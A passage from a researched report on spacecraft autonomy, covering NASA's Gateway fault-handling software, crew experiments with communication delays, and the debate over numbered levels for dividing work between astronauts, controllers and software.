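The main engine had two separate control paths, each with a power switch and a control card. The software could repair an open switch, but a card failure was permanent. The station lost the main engine only if both cards failed.

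The prototype handled a fault in five steps:

1. It compared the station's data with a set of tests.
2. It worked out which fault would explain the failed tests.
3. It tried to repair the fault up to three times, and treated the fault as permanent if none of the repairs worked.
4. It determined what the station had lost, which could be a spare path or the engine itself.
5. If the engine was lost, it calculated a new plan and began to carry it out.

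In the third step, the software waited for the repairs to take effect before considering a new plan, because temporary faults on both paths could look like the loss of the engine.

Switching to the backup engines disrupted activities many hours later. The burn had to take place during a "thermal excursion", a period of unusual temperatures that could last no more than two hours. The next excursion could not begin until at least ten hours after the first had ended. An experiment that needed the second excursion was also supposed to run while a large antenna on Earth was available, between 570 and 690 minutes after ignition. With an hour-long burn, the second excursion could not start before minute 660, which left at most 30 minutes of antenna time for the 30-minute experiment.

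In Aaseng and colleagues' example, the planner could not keep both the antenna time and the preferred order of two experiments. Because the team had ranked the order as more important, the planner moved one experiment out of the antenna's window and dropped the transmission of its data.

| Faults | What the software had to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary only | Repair them and keep the plan |
| One failed card | Keep the plan, with no spare path to the engine |
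| Both cards, more than 20 minutes before ignition | Plan a backup burn and cancel the shutdown of the main engine's heaters |
| Both cards, later than that | Plan a backup burn and extend the heater shutdown, which has already begun |

The prototype distinguished temporary faults from permanent ones and produced the correct plan in all seven scenarios. NASA, in its own account of the demonstration, reports roughly a dozen successful variations and says the Gateway software team would develop the technology further.

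The result is good evidence that diagnosis, planning and execution can work together, but the problem was simple. The software adjusted an existing plan instead of writing a new one. Every fault had a unique pattern of failed tests, no test result was missing, and the backup engines always worked. Aaseng and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous faults would be much harder because the number of combinations grows quickly.

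The prototype also kept using the main engine when one more fault would have disabled that engine. Aaseng and colleagues suggest that a later version could switch to the backup engines at that point. On earlier spacecraft, a flight rule would have determined whether to switch. Software can apply such a rule without supervision, but people still have to decide what the rule should be.

An earlier prototype from the same project covered more kinds of fault. According to Frank, it managed a simulated habitat's power and life support during a 55-minute eclipse, monitored 208 measurements and could respond to 159 faults. The team tried it in eight scenarios.

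### Checking software that nobody will be watching

Gateway's software would have had no record of use before its first flight, so its developers planned to rely on proofs and tests. In *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger wanted verification to begin with the requirements and continue for as long as the software was in use. Developers introduce most serious errors early but usually find them late, when they cost far more to fix.

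One of the team's methods was model checking. A program searches the possible states of a simplified model for dangerous ones, such as a deadlock, where two processes wait for each other and neither can continue. Ordinary tests may never produce the exact timing that causes a deadlock.

The team combined model checking with "assume-guarantee contracts". A contract states what a piece of software may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. In an example from Badger and colleagues, a component accepts power readings only between 0 and 100. If a reading is outside that range, the component can stop and report the error, or switch to a routine that keeps its safety guarantees with some loss of performance.

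Testing was to move from desktop simulations to an emulator called "Gateway in a Box" and then to hardware like the station's own. During flight, a separate monitor would keep checking the contracts and warn the Vehicle System Manager of any violation.

The biggest difficulty was that companies and space agencies in several countries were building the modules, so until late in development the team could test the Vehicle System Manager only with rough versions of the module managers. Dabney and colleagues warn that the finished programs might interact in ways nobody had predicted. Contracts reduce this risk, but only for behavior that someone thought to include in them. Proving that software meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification covers the faults that will occur.

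### What happened to Gateway

The Vehicle System Manager has not run Gateway in space, because NASA halted the station before launching any of it. In March 2026, NASA announced that it would "pause Gateway in its current form" and concentrate on a lunar surface base. Administrator Jared Isaacman avoided calling the station canceled, according to *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026), but Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* (2026) says the new plan effectively cancels it.

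In April, NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on the habitat module, which had widespread corrosion. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that NASA's inspector general estimated the company would not have delivered the module until July 2031 and the station could not have begun operating before 2032. Even without the pause, the software's first test in orbit would have been years away.

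By August, NASA and Northrop Grumman had agreed to turn the module into three demonstration missions on the Moon's surface. The company lists autonomy among the technologies the missions will test, along with power, temperature control and communications. Spaceflight Now's report does not mention the Vehicle System Manager, so it is unclear how much of that software the missions will keep.

### Testing crews with a five-minute delay

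NASA ran its main experiment on moving work from mission control to the crew in May and June 2012. In the study reported in *Autonomous Mission Operations*, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues put four crews of four people in a mock-up habitat at the Johnson Space Center. An astronaut who had flown in space commanded each crew, and the other members were experienced trainers and flight controllers. Eight more flight controllers supported them from a control room.

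Each run covered two hours of an uneventful day on the way back from an asteroid. The crew had 12 activities, including filling a water tank, inspecting the outside of the habitat with a camera and cleaning an exercise machine. In some runs, a valve and a power converter failed. In others, a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

The team used one-way delays of 50 seconds and 300 seconds. It also tried lunar delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds, but left those results out of the main analysis because it could not separate the effect of the delay from that of training. At each of the two longer delays, crews completed five runs with methods like those on the space station and five with new tools:

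- text messages as well as voice
- electronic procedures that showed both the crew and the ground which step the crew had reached
- software that diagnosed some faults and recommended a procedure

| | Effect of the longer delay | Effect of the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Activities completed | About one fewer | No clear difference |
| Crew workload | Rose with the old methods, but not with the new tools | Lower, mainly at the longer delay |
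| Workload of the four busiest flight controllers | Somewhat higher | Somewhat lower |
| Difficulty of coordinating | Higher for both crew and ground | Lower for both |

People rated their workload on a ten-point scale, on which 1 to 3 is satisfactory. With the old methods, the crews' average rose from 3.25 with a 50-second delay to 4.1 with a 300-second delay. With the new tools, it fell slightly as the delay grew, but not by a statistically significant amount. The effects on the flight controllers' workload also narrowly missed significance.

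The crews' comments help explain the results. While waiting for an answer, astronauts using the old methods started other tasks and then had to remember where they had stopped. With text messages, they could read the answer when they were ready. In one case, the software recommended a repair, and a crew member finished it before the ground confirmed it was the right one. Flight controllers liked being able to follow the crew's progress, but some found the extra windows gave them more to monitor.

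The crews always used the old methods first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, though it would not easily explain why the tools helped most at the longer delay. The experiment also tested the tools together, so only the comments indicate which ones mattered.

Parisi and colleagues expect the crew to take over all the moment-to-moment work when the round-trip delay reaches about ten minutes, or 300 seconds each way. In the experiment, crews at that delay still completed nearly as many activities. This is encouraging, but most of the activities were routine, no engine burns were due, and the delay was less than a quarter of the longest one-way delay at Mars.

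### Giving crews real responsibilities

NASA later tested crew autonomy on the space station itself. Frank describes a seven-month test in which astronauts used new software to manage a water-quality analyzer and a set of laptops. They took over the planning, monitoring and fault-finding that ground teams normally did. Crews used the software 22 times, and together they and the software succeeded in 88 percent of the work on the analyzer. NASA could tolerate the failures because neither system was critical, but that success rate would be too low for a system that keeps people alive.

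In another station test, an operator took one action to start a procedure that switched an equipment rack on or off, sending 59 commands and monitoring 236 pieces of data. Three flight controllers would normally do this work. The astronauts could run the rack without specialists on the ground because software carried out most of the steps, so crew autonomy often depends on automation.

More recent tests concern who plans the crew's day. *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling* (Marquez, 2025) describes experiments with Playbook, a scheduling program, in HERA, a NASA habitat for simulating long missions. The program can mark the times when an activity is not allowed and suggest a fix for a schedule that breaks a rule. In the latest series of missions, NASA doubled the number of days crews had to plan for themselves from four to eight, almost 20 percent of the mission. In the previous series,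 crews had scheduled about a quarter of their flexible activities without prompting. People evidently want some control over their time, but Marquez had not yet reported whether the program's aids improved crews' schedules.

### Failures that nobody planned for

All these tools work best on problems their designers expected. In 2013, a pump in one of the space station's two cooling loops shut down automatically. Flight controllers restarted it and began deciding which equipment to turn off to keep it from overheating. After half an hour they realized the loop was still too cold and began to test a valve. Engineers in another room searched manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. Four shifts of specialists worked around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts finally replaced the pump on a spacewalk.

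Parisi and colleagues worked through the first two hours of this failure as if it had happened on the way to Mars, with a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes. The four astronauts would have to make sense of about 30 alarms. Two of them would restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking it, while the other two decided what to switch off. Mission control could still help with analysis and long-term planning, but it would not risk sending commands without knowing the ship's current condition.

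This was an exercise on paper, and Parisi and colleagues call for realistic simulations of such failures. They conclude that the work would overwhelm a small crew without more expertise and data on board.

Software could provide some of that expertise. Reporting on a 2018 meeting of specialists from NASA, the military, universities and industry, Wu and Vera wrote that existing systems could solve only problems similar to earlier ones. They argued against imagining a "mission control in a box" that leaves the crew with little to do, because people were far better at solving new problems. AI has improved so much since then that their comparison is out of date. Their practical questions remain, including how astronauts would find the right information in time and work with the software as a team.

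### The Moon base and Mars

NASA has paused Gateway but still needs spacecraft and habitats that can operate on their own. Its 2026 plan calls for robotic deliveries to the Moon first, then early infrastructure for repeated visits by astronauts, and finally a permanent base. NASA initially aims for a crewed landing every six months, so surface equipment will probably spend long periods unattended. The announcement of the plan covers power, communications and navigation, but not how NASA will divide the base's operation between crew, ground controllers and software.

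NASA has compared several missions to Mars. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis* assumed that the ship would be empty while the crew was on the surface. *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* describes a newer plan, which would send four people on an 850-day mission. Two would spend 30 Martian days on the surface while the other two stayed in orbit. The ship would never be empty, but for a month two astronauts would have to look after it without quick help from Earth.

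## Are numbered levels a good way to divide work between people and machines?

Numbered levels help designers record who does a job, but researchers have argued for decades about whether levels help people and machines work well together. Most of the argument concerns airliners, nuclear plants and cars. It also applies to NASA's scales, because they grew out of work by Sheridan that many of the critics reject.

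### What choosing a level settles

To choose a level, a designer has to decide who is in charge. In the 2005 study, the team chose levels to turn vague requirements for the Crew Exploration Vehicle into ones that engineers could build and test.

*The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) gives similar reasons for using levels at Airbus: they help designers see the problems of each arrangement early, support safety analysis and give different professions a common vocabulary. The paper adds that engineers can't design a good system without knowing what the person and the computer each do and how they depend on each other. That is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to write down the division of work, and a designer could do that without numbers.

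An autonomy level also doesn't show whether the software is ready for its role. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes levels of autonomy, which define the roles of people and machines, from levels of readiness, which describe how mature a technology is. Its scheme, from a partnership of NASA, the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, treats readiness and trust as separate dimensions. The 2003 questionnaire combined them in its trust limit, which depends partly on whether people would accept a function and partly on whether programmers could finish it by the deadline.

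### Objections from cockpits and control rooms

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 to treating automation as a choice between human and machine. Ruscio and colleagues summarize the criticism as saying that designers should ask how to make the two work together. They also point out that automating an action can create a new job, because somebody has to supervise the computer. NASA's Act scale mentions this job only briefly. At Act 6, the human "backs up" the computer, which means noticing a problem, understanding it and being ready to take over. The scale doesn't cover what an astronaut would need in order to do this.

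Changing the level during a flight doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observe that methods for adjusting automation during work still use levels to assign tasks. After a Defense Science Board report on the military role of autonomy, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues addressed wider misconceptions about autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Ruscio and colleagues count this group among the researchers who see no need to develop levels further as a basis for design.

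A second objection is that levels rank combinations of functions that have no inherent order. Airline pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer separately and in many combinations. According to a 2013 FAA report that Jamieson and Skraaning quote in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, several airlines ranked these combinations in fixed levels. With experience, the airlines concluded that the combinations had no fixed order and let pilots use whichever suited the situation.

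Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. Their technical group reviewed two well-known scales over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

NASA's scales avoid part of this problem because designers rate each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this defense and warn that as researchers add scales for different stages, functions and circumstances, they end up describing individual cases instead of making general predictions that designers can use. This matters less to NASA than to a researcher, since a requirement only has to describe one case. But rating functions separately leaves out the links between them, through which one function can disrupt another.

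*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes a different point made by Neelam Naikar, that levels describe who does each job but not who is able to do it. NASA's human-rating rules are mostly about who is able to do each job, because a crew's survival may depend on someone taking over an unfamiliar one.

Levels also don't help designers organize a crew. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated systems or with one that represented the rest, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. NASA's scales have the same gap because they refer to everyone as one "human". For example, a rating of Act 5 means that someone has a veto, but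 it doesn't specify which astronaut.

### Can a level predict how well people will perform?

David Kaber, an engineer who had published a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley in 1999, opened a 2018 journal issue on the subject by defending levels. But he wanted better ones, each with a description of how people respond to it. For a car, this would cover the driver's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

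Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had produced inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, he still wanted to keep levels because they are useful and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that a model with poor predictions could be useful, and thought the lack of a replacement was no reason to trust it. More detailed levels would also need more data, and a critic had predicted in 1985 that nobody would ever collect it. Kaber had also warned against discarding what is good about levels along with their flaws, to which they replied that the idea was already 65 years old.

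The best evidence for levels was a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, which Christopher Wickens co-wrote. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation functioned properly. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse and were less aware of the situation. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

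If the effect applies to spacecraft, a designer choosing between Act 3 and Act 6 has to weigh better routine flights against a better chance of coping when the software fails. The 2003 questionnaire includes questions about both, but it doesn't estimate how people would perform at either level.

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students. They listed these four alongside a study of their own.

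| Participants | What happened with more automation |
|---|---|
| Military personnel without expertise in the task | Routine performance got worse; two other measures showed no trend |
| Active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario | Neither measure showed a trend |
| Air traffic controllers | None of six measures showed a trend |
| Airline pilots | The one measure listed improved |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators | Workload showed no trend; awareness of the situation improved |

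*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) gives the full report of the study in the last row. Operators worked in a complete control-room simulator, either by hand or with software that guided them through procedures at one of three degrees of automation. The results did not support the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues found five faults in the study:

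- The plant failed, in the form of a valve that didn't close, but the software didn't.
- The test of awareness covered which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them out of the loop, and the researchers gave this little weight.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.
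- The researchers didn't measure routine performance, so they had nothing to compare with performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their skeptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). But the first fault is serious, because software that helps operators deal with a broken valve would be expected to make them better at it. The study is a fair guide to how a crew would handle an engine failure while the software works, but a poor one to how they would handle software that recommends the wrong burn.

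Neither side has shown how numbered levels affect astronauts. Evidence from students is a weak basis for designing a cockpit, as the critics say, but a few mixed results from experts don't prove that levels make no difference. Wickens and colleagues seem right to call the question open.

The two sides are closer on when to use levels. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept may not last beyond the first stage of design. Kaber would also use the original kind of level at that stage, to identify possible divisions of work. For detailed design and testing, he adds other methods, including more descriptive levels and ways to study how people and machines coordinate. NASA's engineers used their tool early, when they were writing requirements and had little to test. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, is more optimistic about the model behind levels and argues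 that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's concerns.

### Asking what each party needs from the other

One of the methods Kaber recommends for later stages comes from Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich. Their interdependence analysis begins with what a person and a computer need from each other, not with how much of the task to give the computer. It has four main steps:

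1. Break the job into small tasks and list the knowledge, skills and information each one requires.
2. List the possible teams. For example, software might do a task with a flight controller's support, or the controller might do it with support from the software.
3. Rate the one doing the task as able to do it alone, able but not fully reliable, able only with help, or unable. Then rate whether the supporter's help would make the work more efficient, make it more reliable, be essential, or be impossible to provide.
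4. Wherever help is useful or essential, work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how each can direct the other. The answers become design requirements.

Hart's second prototype, which assessed whether a spacecraft was in a good position for its final approach, is a useful test case for this. The ratings below are illustrative and cover one possible team, in which software does the work and a flight controller supports it.

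| Task | Software | Controller's help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating how far the spacecraft is from its planned position | Can do it alone | Would improve reliability | A display of the tracking data and its age |
| Judging how good the navigation data are | Can do it only with help | Essential | A record of recent disturbances, and a way to enter a judgment |
| Scoring the position | Able but not fully reliable | Would improve reliability | An explanation of which limit raised the score |
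| Choosing whether to fly an extra loop | Can do it only with help | Essential | A clear deadline, and a way to command the loop |

Hart's rating of Decide 2 for the whole function shows that the software still depended on a person, and the table shows where. The score depended heavily on the controller's rating of the navigation data, which suggests that the display should show the controller this effect before they rely on the result.

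With this method, designers have to repeat the ratings for each possible team, and before anyone builds the software, the ratings are opinions, just like answers to the 2003 questionnaire. Kaber notes that the method needs data on what each party can do and on the planned flow of work. It also doesn't settle which party should do a task that either could do alone, or whether automating the task is worth the money, though the 2003 tool at least includes questions about cost.

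### Modeling how astronauts choose a landing site

Designers can replace some of these opinions with measurements. In a 2013 Georgia Tech thesis on lunar landing, Chua studied how astronauts choose a landing site during the final descent. They must choose quickly, and changing the target uses fuel.

The thesis covers three ways to divide the work. In the "Apollo-like" division, the astronaut searches for a site. In the "moderate" one, the computer helps more but the astronaut still chooses the site, and in the "robotic" one, the computer chooses it. Chua ran three experiments with people, one of them with NASA's Astronaut Office in Houston, and compared the Apollo-like and moderate divisions.

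| Part of the comparison | Options |
|---|---|
| Division of work | Apollo-like or moderate |
| Descent path | Baseline or shallow |
| Situation | Normal, or with a lidar warning |
| Total combinations | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |

Chua scored the chosen sites for quality and for closeness to the mission's intended destination, and measured fuel use, decision time and workload. Some participants looked across the whole landing area, while others searched more locally.

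Chua then turned these observations into a computer model of the astronaut. Its rules reflect how many cues people used, which ones, how much weight they gave each and how long they took. The model has separate rules for the Apollo-like and moderate divisions, with the robotic division as a reference. Chua compared the model's choices with those from the experiments and tested it on 1,000 randomly generated landings.

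The comparison with the experiments is the easier test because the rules came from those same experiments. The random landings cover more cases than any group of astronauts could fly, but they can't show how people would behave in a situation that changes the way they think, such as a failure unlike any in the experiments.

The model's advantage over a questionnaire is that it predicts the quality of a landing site or the time a choice takes, which designers can compare with what a mission needs. They can't do that with a trust limit of 4.91, which has meaning only on the questionnaire's own scale. But Chua needed three experiments to study one decision, and the 2003 team had 137 functions to rate. Modeling makes most sense for the few decisions where a poor division of work could kill the crew.

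The thesis still uses levels. Chua uses the experiments and the model to help choose how to divide the work, and records the proposed division on a modified version of Endsley and Kaber's scale, considering normal and abnormal landings separately.

### What later designers chose

NASA's later *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) doesn't use levels. It lists 22 capabilities in four groups: situational awareness, reasoning and acting, collaboration, and engineering. Driving a rover without help, for example, can involve six of them, including sensing the ground, assessing hazards, planning a path and following it.

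The collaboration group covers much of what critics find missing from levels, including sharing knowledge, predicting what others will do, negotiating tasks and building trust. But NASA designed the list to assess its technology and workforce, not to divide work. The definition of an autonomous system allows any mix of people and machines, so engineers could check off every capability without deciding which people or machines provide it.

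Unlike NASA's function-by-function scales, the scale in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) gives a whole spacecraft one number. Baker and Phillips deliberately follow the familiar scales for cars and aircraft because they want to explain autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public. The Air Force Research Laboratory, where Phillips works, sponsored their research.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What the ground does |
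|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong | All the analysis and commanding |
| 1 | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Checks the reports and commands everything |
| 2 | Predicts risks and proposes responses | Starts any response |
| 3 | Responds to faults and risks by itself; proposes mission plans | Approves mission plans |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Checks regularly |
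| 5 | Also sets the terms of its own missions; reports on request | Checks occasionally |

Level 3 divides work in two ways, one for faults and another for missions. Even a scale built around a single number has to separate functions in the middle of its range, where most real systems probably fall.

The only people in this scale are flight controllers, so it doesn't cover astronauts. Baker and Phillips leave out complexity for now, so a satellite with a simple job in an empty orbit could get the same number as one working close to a space station. A second paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), applies the same levels to groups of spacecraft and adds a separate scale for computers on the ground. The ground scale resembles the change from the 2003 tool to FLOAAT, which also dealt with where the computer is.

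Two groups rated different kinds of work separately. At Airbus, Ruscio and colleagues divide work into four stages, each with six levels, and try to give a level the same general meaning at every stage. In their example, a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arriving aircraft is rated 3 for gathering information, 5 for analysis and 2 for choosing. It is rated 0 for acting because controllers still give pilots the instructions themselves. In heavier traffic, the designers might raise choosing to 3 and acting to 4. Airbus was still validating the framework.

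Van Tuijn and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO built directly on the 2003 NASA scales for their naval boats. They wanted a language that designers, engineers, commanders and policymakers could share, so they named each level and described how closely people are involved.

| Level | Dutch name | Human's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | In the loop |
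| 3 | Informed | In the loop |
| 4 | Task delegation | In the loop |
| 5 | Play delegation | On the loop |
| 6 | Goal delegation | On the loop |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | On the loop |
| 8 | Mission delegation | Out of the loop |

A person "in the loop" takes part in the work, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. A "play" is a prepared plan, as in team sports.

The names are easier to remember than numbers, but they blur some of NASA's distinctions. At levels 4 and 5 of the Act scale, a person can veto an action before the computer takes it. The Dutch name uses "veto" for level 7, where a person can only override an action that has already begun.

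A more serious confusion concerns dangerous actions. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe a mode called "human-approved execution", in which the boat also acts if the operator doesn't veto in time. NASA would rate this Act 4, whereas real approval is Act 3, where the computer waits. For an action that could escalate a conflict, the difference matters because it determines whether the boat acts when the operator doesn't respond. The team knew the scales well enough to extend them but still confused the two levels, so people can use the same terms and understand them differently.

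The Dutch team lists confusion about who is in control as one risk of its mixed design, and says it has not yet fully evaluated the claimed benefits.

### One spacecraft, rated both ways

Consider an invented supply ship with nobody aboard, on its way to a crewed station. It repairs its own power faults and then tells flight controllers. It also plans its engine burns, but waits for controllers to approve each one. On Baker and Phillips's scale it is Level 3. NASA's scales might give it these ratings:

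| Job | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring power after a fault | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Planning and making a burn | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

For a lawmaker, Level 3 is a clearer description than eight numbers. It means that the ship fixes its own faults but needs human approval before carrying out a new plan.

An engineer needs to know more than the ship's overall level. At Observe 4, controllers see all the tracking data before a burn and might notice a bad sensor. At Observe 5, they would see only the data the software had selected, but the ship would still be Level 3. If the burn moved from Act 3 to Act 4, the ship would fire its engine unless someone objected in time. Baker and Phillips have no level for this, because a Level 3 spacecraft needs approval for its mission plans and a Level 4 spacecraft acts and then reports.

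Debris creates a worse problem. A Level 3 spacecraft can respond to risks by itself, which includes dodging debris. But dodging also changes the ship's course, which could count as a new mission plan and need approval. Two companies could therefore both build Level 3 ships, one that dodges debris by itself and one that waits for approval. Giving avoidance burns a separate rating of Act 5 would remove the ambiguity.

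This precision takes work. One person would have to answer 264 questions, 33 for each of the eight ratings, and the scores would still need calibration. Adding FLOAAT's autonomy scale would bring the number of ratings to 16, and debris avoidance would add eight more. Designers would have to review all the ratings whenever the software or the mission changed.

Even then, the ratings would not cover how one job affects another. To restore power, the software might switch off a heater that keeps the engine ready to fire. It would report the repair, as Act 6 requires, and controllers would approve the next burn, as Act 3 requires. The engine would be too cold to start, even though every function was working at its assigned level. An interdependence analysis could catch this if someone asked what controllers need to know about the power system before they approve a burn.
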